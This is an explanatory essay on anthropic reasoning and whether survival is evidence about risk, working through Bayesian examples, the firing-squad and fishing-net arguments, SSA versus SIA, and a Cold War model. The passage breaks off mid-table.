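# Can an agent learn its own risk of death from having survived?

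## The question, and what survival does to an estimate of risk

An agent is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, a species, or a computer program that learns. All of these can stop existing, and most have reason to ask how likely that is. The usual way to find out how often something happens is to count it. But an agent can never count its own death, because it must be alive to count, so every history it can look back on is one in which it survived. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, a limit on what an agent can observe that comes from the conditions it needs to exist or keep observing.

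Researchers disagree about what follows from this effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that agents who estimate a danger from their own past will underestimate it, because the pasts that would have corrected the estimate left no observers. The paper applies this argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other catastrophes that could have prevented human beings from existing. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues instead that survival is ordinary evidence that the danger is small. On this view, what an agent should believe depends on the evidence it has, and it makes no difference in itself that the agent could hardly have had any other.

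In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight (2024) imagines someone who takes up chainsaw juggling, practises every weekend for a few months without an accident, and tells a friend that it is perfectly safe. The friend answers that a dead juggler would not be around to say so. Dynomight thinks the friend is right to object, but for a different reason. There were already strong reasons to think chainsaw juggling dangerous, and a few months of luck are too little to outweigh them. On this account the juggler's survival is some evidence of safety, but it takes some arithmetic to work out how much.

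### From survival to a number

Suppose the danger comes in steps, such as weekends, years or rounds of a game. The hazard, h, is the chance that the agent dies in one step, given that it survived the earlier ones. If h is constant, the agent survives n steps with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. For ten steps, that is about 35% if h is 1/10 and about 0.1% if h is 1/2.

The agent does not know h, so before the first step it spreads its belief over the values h might have. This spread is its prior. The likelihood of each value is the probability of surviving ten steps if h has that value. To apply Bayes's rule, the agent multiplies the prior for each value by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, the belief the agent should hold given that it survived. Since (1 − h)ⁿ is larger when h is smaller, survival moves belief towards the lower hazards,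 unless the agent was already certain of a single value.

The simplest prior is the uniform one, which treats every hazard h between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaging (1 − h)ⁿ over that range gives 1/(n + 1), which is the agent's initial probability of surviving n steps. Its initial probability of surviving n + 1 steps is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the probability that an agent that has survived n steps will survive the next one. The expected hazard is 1 minus this probability, or 1/(n + 2). It is 1/2 before any steps, 1/12 (about 8%) after ten, and 1% after ninety-eight.

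An agent that divided its deaths by its steps so far would get zero. This estimate is probably too low, since a hazard can't be negative. Thomas points out that the same is true when nobody's existence is at stake. If a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, its chance of heads is probably still above zero.

The formula is an old one, applied here to survival. Laplace (1814) derived it in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* for any event that has happened many times in a row, and used it on the sunrise. Counting 1,826,213 days of recorded history, he put the odds on the next sunrise at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days, so the rule is for someone who knows only the run itself. The rule also requires a constant hazard. Laplace remarks that if we change the coin at every throw, we learn nothing about the next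 throw from the past ones.

The uniform prior is a convention, and other priors lead to quite different estimates from the same record of survival. Dynomight starts with an average guess of a 1% chance of nuclear war per year, then updates it on 62 years without one. The estimate falls to 0.637% if the prior is spread broadly over possible annual risks, but only to 0.986% if it is concentrated near 1%.

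An agent's estimate of its long-term survival depends even more on the prior. Zabell (1989) shows in *The Rule of Succession* that, under the uniform prior, an agent that has survived n steps should give itself a chance of (n + 1)/(N + 1) of surviving N steps in total. After ten steps, it should expect about an even chance of surviving another ten and about a 1% chance of reaching a thousand. However long it has survived, such an agent never becomes confident that it will survive forever. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, discuss a rule that the British scientist Haldane proposed in 1932, which gives positive probability to a run never breaking. For a survivor, one way to do this is to put some belief on a hazard of exactly zero. Suppose an agent puts half its belief there and spreads the other half uniformly. After ten steps, it will be 11/12 sure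 that the hazard is zero, and it will expect a hazard of 1/144 at the next step, compared with 1/12 under the uniform prior alone.

### Twenty thousand agents

Two possible hazards are enough to show what survival does to the beliefs of a whole population. Let 10,000 agents face a hazard of 1/2 in every round, and another 10,000 a hazard of 1/10. No agent knows which group it is in, and each starts with even odds on the two. This is roughly how things stand after ten rounds, and what happens in the one after:

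| Hazard per round | Agents at the start | Alive after ten rounds | Deaths in round eleven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 10,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 10,000 | 3,487 | 349 |

All the survivors have the same evidence, ten rounds without dying, so they should all hold the same belief. That evidence is about 357 times as probable under the low hazard as under the high one, so every survivor should give the high hazard a probability of about 0.3%. Ten of them are badly wrong, because they believe their chance of dying in the next round is about one in ten when it is one in two. They reasoned correctly, and better reasoning could not have helped them, because their experience was the same as that of the other 3,487.

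Yet the belief is exactly right about the survivors as a group, since ten in 3,497 is 0.3%. This match is called calibration. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, events he gives a probability of, for example, 30% happen 30% of the time. The survivors' estimates for round eleven are also calibrated. Each expects a 10.1% chance of dying in that round, and about 354 of the 3,497, or 10.1%, do.

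This result holds for any choice of hazards and rounds. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the manual for the statistics software Stan, gives the general argument. If we draw the true value at random from the prior, generate data from it, and apply Bayes's rule to the data, a 90% posterior interval will contain the true value 90% of the time. The argument applies to any kind of data, including the observation "I am still alive".

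### Two senses of "underestimate"

The claim that survivors systematically underestimate their risk can mean two things. It can mean that in a particular world where the hazard is high, the agents still alive believe it is lower than it is. This is true of the ten, and it would be true of every survivor if all 20,000 had faced the hazard of 1/2. The claim can also mean that survivors are miscalibrated, with estimates that are too low on average across all the worlds an agent thought possible, weighted by how probable the agent thought each one. The survivors in the example are not miscalibrated in this sense.

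Within a single world, survivors can also either overestimate or underestimate the hazard. Suppose agents start with a uniform prior and the true hazard is 1/100. After ten steps the survivors expect a hazard of 1/12, which is about eight times too high. Their estimate falls to the true value at step 98, and only about 37% of the original agents survive that long. After that the survivors underestimate the hazard, and their error grows the longer they survive. If the hazard is 1/2, the estimate is too low from the first step onwards.

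*"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy*, a post on the blog The Pennsylvania Heretic, argues that survivors wear "alive-tinted glasses" and supports this with a simulation. The simulation starts with 100,000 worlds of ten people each, and each grade of disaster, from minor to total, has a 1% chance of occurring per year. When disasters could do lasting harm to a world's growth, the average observer, estimating rates from local history, put the worst survivable disasters at about half their true frequency. This effect is real, and it is error in the first sense. But the observers only count past disasters and have no prior over possible rates, so the result leaves open whether an observer who had a prior and updated it by Bayes's rule would be miscalibrated.

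An outsider who knows that the hazard is 1/2 can correctly predict that the survivors will be too optimistic. A survivor cannot use this prediction, because it depends on the number she is trying to find. If she raised her estimate anyway, in case she is one of the ten, the other 3,487, who have the same evidence, would have to raise theirs too, and the group would then expect more deaths than it suffers.

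Calibration does depend on the prior, though. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian *expects* to be well calibrated, but that expectation rests on the Bayesian's own picture of the world. Suppose that 10,000 agents face the hazard of 1/2 and only 100 face the hazard of 1/10, while every agent still begins with even odds. After ten rounds, about ten of the first group and 35 of the second are alive. The high hazard now threatens 22% of the survivors, but each survivor puts the probability of facing it at 0.3%. These agents do underestimate their risk in the second sense, because their prior understated how common the high hazard was.

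### How survivors come to be in the sample

Survivorship bias is the error of treating those who came through a selection as typical of all who entered it. In the textbook case, someone who inspects planes returning from combat sees only the kinds of damage that a plane can survive. The bias is common, and it is the main reason people distrust arguments from survival. Whether it affects a given argument depends on how the survivors got into the sample.

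Thomas illustrates this with David, who studies the Mediterranean diet. If David seeks out ten centenarians who follow the diet, he learns little or nothing about it from their hundred years without a fatal heart attack, since he could have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he instead picks ten followers at random while they are young, and all ten live to a hundred, he has good evidence that the diet is healthy, even if they are the same ten people.

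Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, gives a mathematical version of the same split. High school students' true ability follows a bell curve around zero, and their measured ability is the true one plus random error of the same spread. A college admits everyone who measures above zero. A college professor who sees a measurement of 1 should estimate the student's true ability at 0.5, just as if there had been no selection, because admission selected students and measurements together and weak students mostly failed to get in. A high school teacher, however, may be allowed to make predictions only from measurements above zero, so that each student, however weak, supplies a measurement that passes. Many of these measurements are flukes, so she should estimate only 0.10 from a measurement of 1.

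A situation like the teacher's would arise among the twenty thousand agents if someone restarted each agent that died, with the same hazard and no memory, until it got through ten rounds. Eventually all 20,000 would be survivors, and half of them would face the hazard of 1/2. An agent that knows about the restarts should stay at even odds of facing that hazard, because it was going to find itself with ten clean rounds whatever its hazard. If it instead arrives at 0.3%, it is miscalibrated because of survivorship bias. Statisticians long assumed that Bayesian reasoning needs no correction for selection. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, calls this view conventional wisdom and presents an alternative. An agent reasoning from its own survival has to ask whether a more dangerous world would have contained fewer agents in its position, which is true in the original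 example but not with the restarts.

The same bias can distort a check of whether forecasts are accurate. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knows the exact probability that each of 100,000 events will happen by its deadline, and scored the forecasts while some deadlines still lay ahead. The score included events that had already happened but not those still pending, so the perfect forecasts looked too low. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 35 of 2,018 settled questions had deadlines still to come, and including them raised the measured frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. Judging the twenty thousand agents by only the 354 who died in round eleven would be misleading in a similar way, because all 354 died although each had put the chance at about 10%.

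### What differs from case to case

In the example, the danger always kills, no agent sees another die, both groups exist side by side, and the agent that learns is the one at risk of dying. Few cases people care about have all four features.

Many dangers are not always fatal, so an agent can count near misses even though it can never count its own deaths. For example, a volcanic eruption that could have ended a species but did not leaves ash. An agent can also learn from other agents' deaths. A survivor who has watched 9,990 of its 10,000 neighbours die, and who knows they all faced the same hazard, will not believe that the hazard is 1/10.

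How an agent should treat its own existence is harder to settle. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues that the difficulty comes from sampling, not from anything special about observers, and uses wolves as an example. Suppose a forest holds either one pack of five or one pack of ten, at even odds, and a guide is certain to show you a wolf either way. Seeing the wolf doesn't change the odds. If both packs live in the forest and you glimpse a wolf at random, it comes from the larger pack with probability 2/3. The twenty thousand agents are like the forest with both packs, because the safer group really does contain more survivors that an agent could be. A species that knows of one planet with one past might be in either situation. If it treats the presence of somebody to look back as certain from the start, it learns nothing from having survived, but philosophers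 disagree about whether it may treat that as certain.

Some learners survive their mistakes. A breeder who loses animals remembers which ones died, and a procedure that trains computer programs can discard a thousand failed programs and keep a record of each. Such a learner can estimate a hazard that none of the animals or programs could have measured for itself.

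## The firing squad and the revolver: whether survival is evidence at all

The twenty thousand agents could lower their estimates only because each counted its own survival as evidence. Some philosophers have denied that a survivor learns anything from being alive, since nobody ever observes the alternative. The example they argue over comes from John Leslie's book *Universes* (1989). As Rolston (1991) describes it in a review, a firing squad of fifty sharpshooters fires at a prisoner, and all of them miss. Leslie thought the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, and should not dismiss the question on the grounds that he would not be there to ask it if they hadn't all missed. Those grounds are true, but they don't explain why fifty good shots missed.

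Even with a smaller squad, the prisoner should strongly suspect a plot to spare him. *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a dozen expert marksmen. Suppose each aims to kill and independently misses one time in ten. The probability that all twelve miss is then one in a trillion. Suppose also that before the shots the prisoner gave the plot only one chance in a million, and that under the plot all twelve would certainly miss. By Bayes's rule, he should now put the odds at about a million to one in favour of the plot. With fifty marksmen, the odds would be 10⁴⁴ to one.

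This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the shots are independent. If all the rifles came from a batch with bent sights, twelve misses would be no great surprise either. Survival is evidence for every explanation that made the misses likely, and the prisoner has to choose among those partly by how plausible they were beforehand. The choice matters if the squad reloads. If the marksmen are sparing him, he will probably survive the second volley too. If he was certain from the start that they were trying to hit him and that their rifles were sound, he must attribute his survival to luck and expect the second volley to kill him.

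The prisoner's survival is surprising even though any exact pattern of bullet holes in the wall was improbable, because only a few of the possible patterns leave him alive. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, answers a similar objection about the origin of life with a comparison to cards. Every exact shuffle is improbable, but a royal flush is surprising in a way that an ordinary shuffle isn't, because it belongs to a small class of hands that we can pick out in advance.

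### The fishing net

The objection to the prisoner's reasoning grew out of a debate about whether the universe was designed. Life as we know it seems to require that certain physical constants fall within a narrow range, and they do. According to the fine-tuning argument, this was more likely if a designer set the constants than if mindless natural processes did, so it is evidence of a designer. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that we could not have observed constants that rule out life. He argued likewise that the prisoner could not have observed his own death and so learns nothing about the marksmen from being alive.

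This objection draws on a comparison with a fishing net that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. In the version in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen 2012), someone nets a large fish from a pond, which seems to be evidence that the pond contains mostly large fish. He then notices that the holes in the net are too big to hold small fish. The net was certain to bring up one fish, and that fish had to be large, so he learns nothing about the pond from the catch.

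P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true. The angler went wrong by comparing P(large fish | mostly large) with P(large fish | mostly small), which leaves out the net. If he includes the net in the assumptions to the right of the bar, both probabilities are 1, and he correctly concludes that the catch favours neither hypothesis. Many philosophers have concluded that, in general, information about how an observation came about (I) belongs on the right. To see whether E favours one hypothesis over another, they compare P(E | H₁ and I) with P(E | H₂ and I).

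In the prisoner's case, E is "I observe that I am alive". If I includes "I am here to make observations", then E is certain whatever the marksmen intended. Both likelihoods are 1, and survival favours neither hypothesis. The same reasoning would apply to any survivor, so the twenty thousand agents would have to stay at even odds however many rounds they survived.

### What belongs in the background

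Kotzen thinks this conclusion is so implausible that it counts against the principle that leads to it. He also points out that the principle doesn't make clear how much information belongs in I. The size of the holes is a fact about how the angler got his evidence, but so is the fact that he ended up with a large fish. If the second fact is included in I, E is certain under every hypothesis, and nothing is ever evidence for anything. Someone who wants to include the net in I but not the catch needs a principled reason for treating them differently.

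Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, argues that Sober put the wrong information in the background. According to Kotzen, Weisberg would include only conditional facts about what the observer could not have observed. The prisoner's background would then include "if they hit me, I will not observe anything", which he knew before the shots and which is true whatever the marksmen intend. It doesn't imply that he will survive. With only this in the background, the probability that he observes himself alive is 1 if the marksmen are sparing him and one in a trillion if twelve of them are trying to kill him. Kotzen thinks it is misguided to look for the right line between what belongs in the background and what doesn't, and would give up the principle that makes such a line necessary.

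The net also differs from the squad in the same way that the restarted agents differed from the original twenty thousand. An angler who keeps casting until something stays in the net is sure to end up with a large fish. But suppose he casts only once, at a fish picked at random, and a small one would slip through. If large fish make up 90% of the fish in the pond under one hypothesis and 10% under the other, a large catch is nine times as probable under the first. The squad resembles the single cast, because a volley that kills the prisoner isn't replaced by another.

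The calculation is the same even though an angler can see an empty net and a prisoner can't see his own corpse. If bringing up an empty net killed the angler instantly, a large fish would still be nine times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so an angler who caught one would have the same evidence as if empty nets were harmless.

The prisoner can treat "I am alive" as background knowledge, provided he does so throughout the calculation. He can start from his odds before the volley, a million to one against a plot, and multiply them by a likelihood ratio of a trillion to one in favour, which gives a million to one in favour. Or he can assume from the start that he is alive. The likelihood ratio is then 1, but his starting odds must also be odds *given that he is alive*, and those are already a million to one in favour of a plot. Using Sober's objection to keep the prisoner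 at his original odds combines the starting odds from the first method with the likelihoods from the second, so his survival never enters the calculation. A philosopher who compares likelihoods without assigning prior odds avoids this inconsistency, but cannot tell the prisoner how confident he should be.

Leslie had his own fishing parable. In Rolston's summary, the angler's apparatus accepts only fish 23.2576 inches long, and every fish in the lake turns out to be that length. The apparatus explains why the angler caught no fish of another length, but not why the lake contained fish that fitted it. Similarly, the fact that dead prisoners observe nothing doesn't explain why this prisoner is alive.

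Sober later changed his mind about the prisoner. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), he conceded that the survivor does have evidence about the marksmen, but he kept his objection to the fine-tuning argument. The prisoner existed before the shots and had beliefs about the squad that he could then revise, whereas nobody existed before the constants of the universe took their values. This difference might justify treating the two cases differently.

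Kotzen doubts that this difference matters, and gives an example in which a person's existence depends on the danger. Suppose you learn that soon after conception you were a fertilised egg in a petri dish, and that the doctors either stored it carefully or threw it around the lab. You had no beliefs at the time, but it is natural to take your existence now as evidence that they were careful. Kotzen adds that other people can certainly treat your existence as evidence, since nothing guaranteed that they would observe it. If you can't do the same, then you and a friend with the same facts about the doctors must draw different conclusions.

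Philosophers still disagree about whether the existence of life is evidence about the universe. Baxter argues that if life is extremely rare, its existence supports theories on which many histories are real, provided that life is "legitimate evidence rather than something to be conditioned away". The LessWrong post with the dozen marksmen rejects the fine-tuning argument without appealing to a selection effect, but still treats the firing squad as a challenge it must answer. It is close to settled, though, that an agent already alive when the danger arrived can treat its survival as evidence.

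### Two guns

One way to test the view that survival is no evidence is to imagine acting on it. Suppose you have to fire one of two guns at yourself. One goes off with probability 1/1000 and the other with probability 999/1000, and you can't tell them apart. You pick one at random, pull the trigger, and survive. How likely is it that you are holding the safer gun?

You were equally likely to pick either gun. The probability of picking the safer gun and surviving was 1/2 × 0.999, and for the more dangerous one it was 1/2 × 0.001. The first is 0.999 of the total, so the probability that you are holding the safer gun is 0.999. Your risk from firing it again is about 0.2%, compared with 50% for the first shot.

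A person who thinks survival is uninformative will disagree. On that view, you are still equally likely to be holding either gun. So if you have to fire a second shot, it makes no difference whether you keep the gun or switch, and you should switch if somebody offers you a penny.

Now let two million people play, half of whom happen to pick each gun. After one shot, 999,000 of those with the safer gun are alive and 1,000 of those with the more dangerous one. This is roughly what happens if all the survivors keep their guns for the second shot, and if they all switch:

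| Second shot | Alive, safer gun first | Alive, more dangerous gun first | Total alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the gun | 998,001 | 1 | 998,002 |
| Switch guns | 999 | 999 | 1,998 |

People who keep their guns have about a 50% chance of surviving both shots, and nearly all of their risk comes from the first. People who switch have about a one in a thousand chance, because they fire the dangerous gun once whichever gun they started with. The switchers each gain a penny, but almost a million more of them die than if they had kept their guns.

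The person who refuses to update can avoid this. Before the first shot, anybody can see that keeping the same gun is the better plan, so he could adopt that plan and stick to it while still insisting that the odds on the guns are even. He would live as long as anyone else. But his stated belief would then have nothing to do with what he does, and it would mislead him as soon as he relied on it. If someone offered to let him skip the second shot for a price, he would pay what it is worth to escape a 50% chance of death, when his real risk is 0.2%. The example can't refute someone who thinks probabilities have no bearing on choices, but it gives everyone else a strong reason to update.

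### When belief changes and the plan does not

With two guns, survival is useful evidence because the survivor can switch to the other gun. In some games the survivor can't switch, and defenders of the anthropic shadow have used one such game to argue that survivors can't learn anything of value.

In this game, a player has a revolver with six chambers. Between one and five of them hold bullets, but she doesn't know how many. In each round she spins the cylinder and fires at an antique vase. If the chamber is empty, she wins a prize and may go on. If it isn't, the vase shatters and the game is over, but nobody dies. Before any round she can stop and take the vase home.

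Suppose the prize is $100 and the vase is worth $150. With n bullets, each shot is harmless with probability (6 − n)/6, and a player who fires until the vase breaks wins $100 × (6 − n)/n on average. That is $500 with one bullet and $20 with five. If she first thinks one to five bullets are equally likely, she expects to win $174, which is more than the vase is worth, so she plays.

Suppose she fires five times and the vase is still standing. According to the argument for the shadow, she has learned nothing, because the only record she can have while she is still in the game is an unbroken run of empty chambers. Given that she is still playing, such a run has a probability of 1 however many bullets there are.

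The objection raised in the prisoner's case applies here too. She has no reason to take it for granted that she is still playing, because the vase could have shattered, and with more bullets it probably would have. Given that it did not, Bayes's rule raises the probability of a single bullet from 20% to 71% and lowers her estimate of the risk on the next shot from 50% to 23%. Her expected winnings from playing on rise from $174 to about $405.

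But this doesn't change what she does, because each empty chamber makes playing look better, and she was already willing to play when it looked worst. If the revolver holds five bullets, she should have taken the vase at the start, but she can't learn this in time by playing, because the only event that would show her the danger also ends the game. This part of the argument for the shadow is correct. Information is useful to an agent only if it might lead the agent to act differently, and in this game learning that she has survived never does.

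But that is a claim about strategy, and it doesn't follow that her beliefs should stay the same. When the argument appeared online, critics pointed out that a person can have excellent reasons to become more confident in a plan she already has. It would be strange to fire a hundred times, hear a hundred clicks, and be no surer than before that the next shot will be harmless.

Small changes to the game make survival affect her choices too. Suppose the vase is worth $300. At the start she should take it, since she expects only $174 from playing. But suppose someone forces her to play five rounds before she may stop, and the vase survives. She should now continue, since she expects $405 from doing so. If she refused to update, she would stop and lose about $105 in expectation. Many real dangers resemble this version more than the original, because people are exposed to them without having chosen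 to be.

In another version of the game, the danger can grow. The revolver starts empty, and before each shot a coin toss decides whether a bullet is added and left in. The player can't see the result. The vase is worth $150 again, so another shot is worth firing as long as the risk is below 40%. A player who ignores the vase's survival expects half a bullet more each round, puts the risk in round five at 42%, and stops after four. But if the vase has survived four rounds, probably fewer than half the tosses added a bullet. A player who accounts for this puts the risk in round five at 33%, and her estimate doesn't reach 40% until round eight. She plays seven rounds and wins about $345 on average, including the vase if she still has it, compared with about $335 for the player who stops after four.

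A defender of the shadow can reply that the better player didn't learn this during the game, since she could have written "stop after seven rounds" on a card before the first shot. That is true, but to work out what to write, she would have to ask how many bullets the revolver is likely to contain if she reaches round eight. The answer is the same probability that Bayes's rule gives her when she gets there.

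### What the agent would have wanted beforehand

The card suggests a more general argument against refusing to update. An agent that knows it will face a danger can decide in advance what to believe and do if it survives. If it would choose in advance to treat survival as evidence, but refuses to once it has survived, it goes against its earlier judgement despite having learned nothing it hadn't planned for. Philosophers call a way of reasoning reflectively inconsistent if an agent that uses it would, on reflection, choose to stop.

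The argument is meant to show that this happens in every case where the agent exists before the danger. In any situation where an agent might die, we can imagine that it instead goes on existing but can only do nothing from then on. Everything else in the world stays the same, and so does the value the agent places on each outcome. Since the agent affects nothing after that point, every plan has the same results as before and is exactly as good. But in the imagined version the agent never stops existing, so there is no selection effect, and the best plan treats "I can still act" as ordinary evidence. Since the two versions rank all plans alike, the best plan in the real version also treats it as ordinary evidence.

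An example shows how much can be lost by refusing to count survival as evidence. A coin has a harmless side and a fatal side. You think it equally likely that the coin is fair and that it always lands on the harmless side. Before each toss, you state a probability p that it will land on the fatal side, and a friend gets 1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²) points, where x is 1 if it lands on the fatal side and 0 if it doesn't. Your friend gets the most points on average if you state the probability you ought to believe, and she keeps them even if you die.

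After seven harmless tosses, someone who refuses to update still says 25%, which is half of the 50% chance that the coin is fair. Bayes's rule gives 1 in 258. If you are planning before the first toss, you can work out which p would earn your friend the most on the eighth, counting every way the game might go. That p is also 1 in 258, and a plan to say 25% would earn her about 30 points fewer on that toss alone. This argument requires only that you care how many points she gets, not that you have a view about selection effects.

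The ghost is only a device for checking the calculation. By stipulation, its existence is worth exactly as much to the agent as being dead, so an agent that expects a pleasant or horrible afterlife has to count that in both versions. This answers some readers' objection that, if they expected to have experiences after death, they would care a great deal what those experiences were like and would plan differently.

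The argument depends on what the agent cares about. If you gave no weight to tosses that kill you, perhaps because you only want to be right while you are alive, you would do best to put the chance of dying at zero every time, since you would be right whenever it counted. Zero is even further below 25% than the Bayesian answer, so this doesn't support the view that survivors should stay as worried as they were at the start. But it does mean that an agent has a reason to estimate its risk correctly only if it cares about what happens if it dies.

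A more serious limit is that the agent must have existed beforehand. The prisoner, the people with the two guns and the player with the vase could all have made a plan before the first shot. Someone born after a danger had passed could not have, and neither could a species whose existence depended on avoiding one. Such observers can still imagine a plan they would have made, but the right plan may depend on how they reason about having come to exist, and the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions are two rival rules for that reasoning. Kotzen's petri dish example suggests that being absent at the time makes no difference, but it relies on an intuition about one case, and the egg could not have made a plan.

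## The Cold War: what one escape says about the danger

Most people alive today were born after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and would never have existed if it had led to human extinction. Some people conclude that we can learn nothing from humanity's survival about how dangerous the Cold War was. Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* states this view in order to argue against it. On this view, humanity could have blown itself up in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds, and you would still have been born in one of the other 1%.

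Whether the conclusion follows depends on what a person may infer from the fact that they exist. Philosophers have two main rules for this, and a story from Neal's (2006) *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* shows how they differ. A sailor regularly visits two ports, and in each a woman wants to have a child with him. He tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he has one child, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he has never read. You are a child of this sailor. You know he decided this way, but you haven't seen the guidebook either. How likely is it that you are his only child?

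Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random observer from those in your world. If you count only the sailor's children as observers you might have been, at least one exists whichever way the coin lands. You therefore learn nothing about the coin from existing, and the probability of heads is 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number. Tails produces twice as many children as heads, so it gets twice the weight, and the probability of heads is 1/3. Neal thinks 1/3 is clearly right, and suggests considering the question from your mother's position. If the coin landed heads, she had only an even chance of being the one chosen, and if it landed tails, she was sure to have you.

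You then read in the guidebook that your city comes first. An only child was certain to read this, and one of two children had an even chance, so it doubles the odds of heads under either rule. The probability that you are an only child rises to 2/3 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA.

SSA treats you as a random draw from a set of observers called your reference class, and its answer can depend on which class you choose. If you count all human beings instead of only the sailor's children, his children make up almost twice as large a share of the class after tails as after heads. SSA then gives heads a probability of about 1/3 before you open the guidebook, the same as SIA. SSA doesn't specify which class to use. Under SIA the choice doesn't matter, as long as the class includes everybody who might be you.

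Both rules have consequences that many people find hard to accept. Suppose there will be either a billion humans in total or a trillion, at even odds, and you know that you are among the first billion. Under SSA, your exact place in the order of births is 1,000 times as probable if the total is a billion, so you should be almost certain that humanity will end early. This is the Doomsday argument. SIA cancels it by making the trillion 1,000 times as probable before you take your place into account. But someone who uses SIA must also favour a theory with ten trillion intelligent species in the universe over one with ten species by a trillion to one, before any experiment to decide between them. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every rule other than SIA leads to the Doomsday argument, so there may be no rule that avoids both consequences.

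### Taylor's calculation

A survivor of the Cold War may not have to choose. Taylor at first thought that SSA would support the anthropic shadow in a universe with only one inhabited planet, but later found she had misapplied it.

Her model has one inhabited planet with a latent risk, which is the chance that a cold war there would end in extinction. This risk is either high (99%) or low (10%), depending on such things as how prone people are to conflict and how the rival powers are organised. The planet either has a cold war or doesn't, so there are four kinds of world, all equally likely. A billion people live before the period when a cold war could happen, and another billion live after it unless humanity has died out. For simplicity, Taylor ignores the people who live during that period.

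Each kind of world with a cold war splits in two, depending on whether humanity survives. This is how likely each outcome is for someone who does not yet know when she lives:

| Latent risk | What happens | People who ever live | SSA | SIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Cold war, extinction | 1 billion | 24.75% | 14.3% |
| High | Cold war, survival | 2 billion | 0.25% | 0.29% |
| High | No cold war | 2 billion | 25% | 28.9% |
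| Low | Cold war, extinction | 1 billion | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Low | Cold war, survival | 2 billion | 22.5% | 26.0% |
| Low | No cold war | 2 billion | 25% | 28.9% |

The SSA column is the prior. For the SIA column, we multiply each prior by the number of people and rescale, so the outcomes with extinction count half as much. The three high-risk rows add up to 50% under SSA and 43.6% under SIA.

Then she learns that she lives after a cold war. That leaves only the two rows in which a cold war happened and humanity survived. Half the people in each of those worlds live after the war, so being one of them doesn't favour either world. Under SSA the odds are 22.5 to 0.25, or 90 to 1, in favour of low risk, and SIA gives the same ratio. The probability of high risk is now 1 in 91, about 1.1%. If she uses SSA, her estimate of the chance that another cold war would kill everyone falls from 54.5% to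 11%.

It is easy to see why the rules agree if we write them side by side. Let P(w) be the prior probability of a world w, n(w) the number of people in it who have your evidence, and N(w) the number in your reference class. The probability you should give to w is then proportional to

- P(w) × n(w)/N(w) under SSA,
- P(w) × n(w) under SIA.

The only difference is the division by N(w). In Taylor's model, the two remaining worlds have the same two billion people, living at the same times, so dividing by N(w) changes nothing. This is true for any values of the risks and any reference class that includes the survivors.

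Someone who wants to leave the high risk at 50% therefore needs a different rule. Taylor asks defenders of the shadow to state their rule precisely enough that others can apply it to any situation and see what else it implies. In a comment on Thomas's paper, Trammell (2024) argues that such a rule would have to first settle what time you live at, then spread your belief over the worlds where somebody is alive at that time, in the original proportions. Trammell doubts that anyone endorses this rule.

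The 90 to 1 result depends heavily on the high risk being as extreme as 99%. If it were 50%, survival would favour the low risk by only 1.8 to 1. Survival also barely separates a 10% risk from no risk, since it is 90% probable even with the 10% risk. Someone who starts with a uniform prior over the possible risks would lower her estimate of the risk from 1/2 to 1/3 after surviving. One escape is good evidence that the Cold War was not almost sure to kill everybody, but learning much more requires other evidence, such as the record of nuclear false alarms.

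Taylor also reports an objection from Michael Vassar that doesn't depend on either rule. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild. Suppose half a billion people live after a nuclear war in Taylor's model, instead of none. If the latent risk is high, then over 98% of the people who live after a cold war, weighted by the probability of each outcome, live after one that turned nuclear. So someone who still believes the risk is high should expect to find traces of past nuclear wars in the ground. We find none, and we can't explain their absence by saying that a nuclear war would have left no one to look.

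### When the rules disagree

In the discussion of Taylor's post, readers replied that SSA still leaves a shadow in other settings. There, someone who uses SSA continues to give more weight to a high risk than someone who uses SIA, even after both have survived. The formulas show that this happens only when the worlds that fit your evidence differ in how many people they contain.

They can differ because the risk also affects how many people are still to come. Suppose there will be a second cold war with the same latent risk as the first, and another billion people will live if humanity survives it. You live between the two wars. If the risk is high, the second war will almost certainly end humanity, and your generation makes up half of everyone who ever lives. If it is low, your generation probably makes up only a third. SSA therefore favours the high risk more than SIA does, and the difference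 is larger if a trillion people would follow the second war instead of a billion.

They can also differ because there are other inhabited planets. Suppose there are a hundred, all with the same latent risk, and each has a cold war. If the risk is high, one planet survives and 101 billion people live in total, one billion of them after a cold war. If the risk is low, 90 planets survive and 190 billion people live in total, 90 billion of them after a cold war. For someone who lives after a cold war and whose reference class includes everyone on these planets, SSA gives odds of about 48 to 1 in favour of low risk.

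The probability of high risk after surviving one cold war, starting from even odds, is then as follows:

| Situation | SSA | SIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One planet, nothing further ahead | 1.1% | 1.1% |
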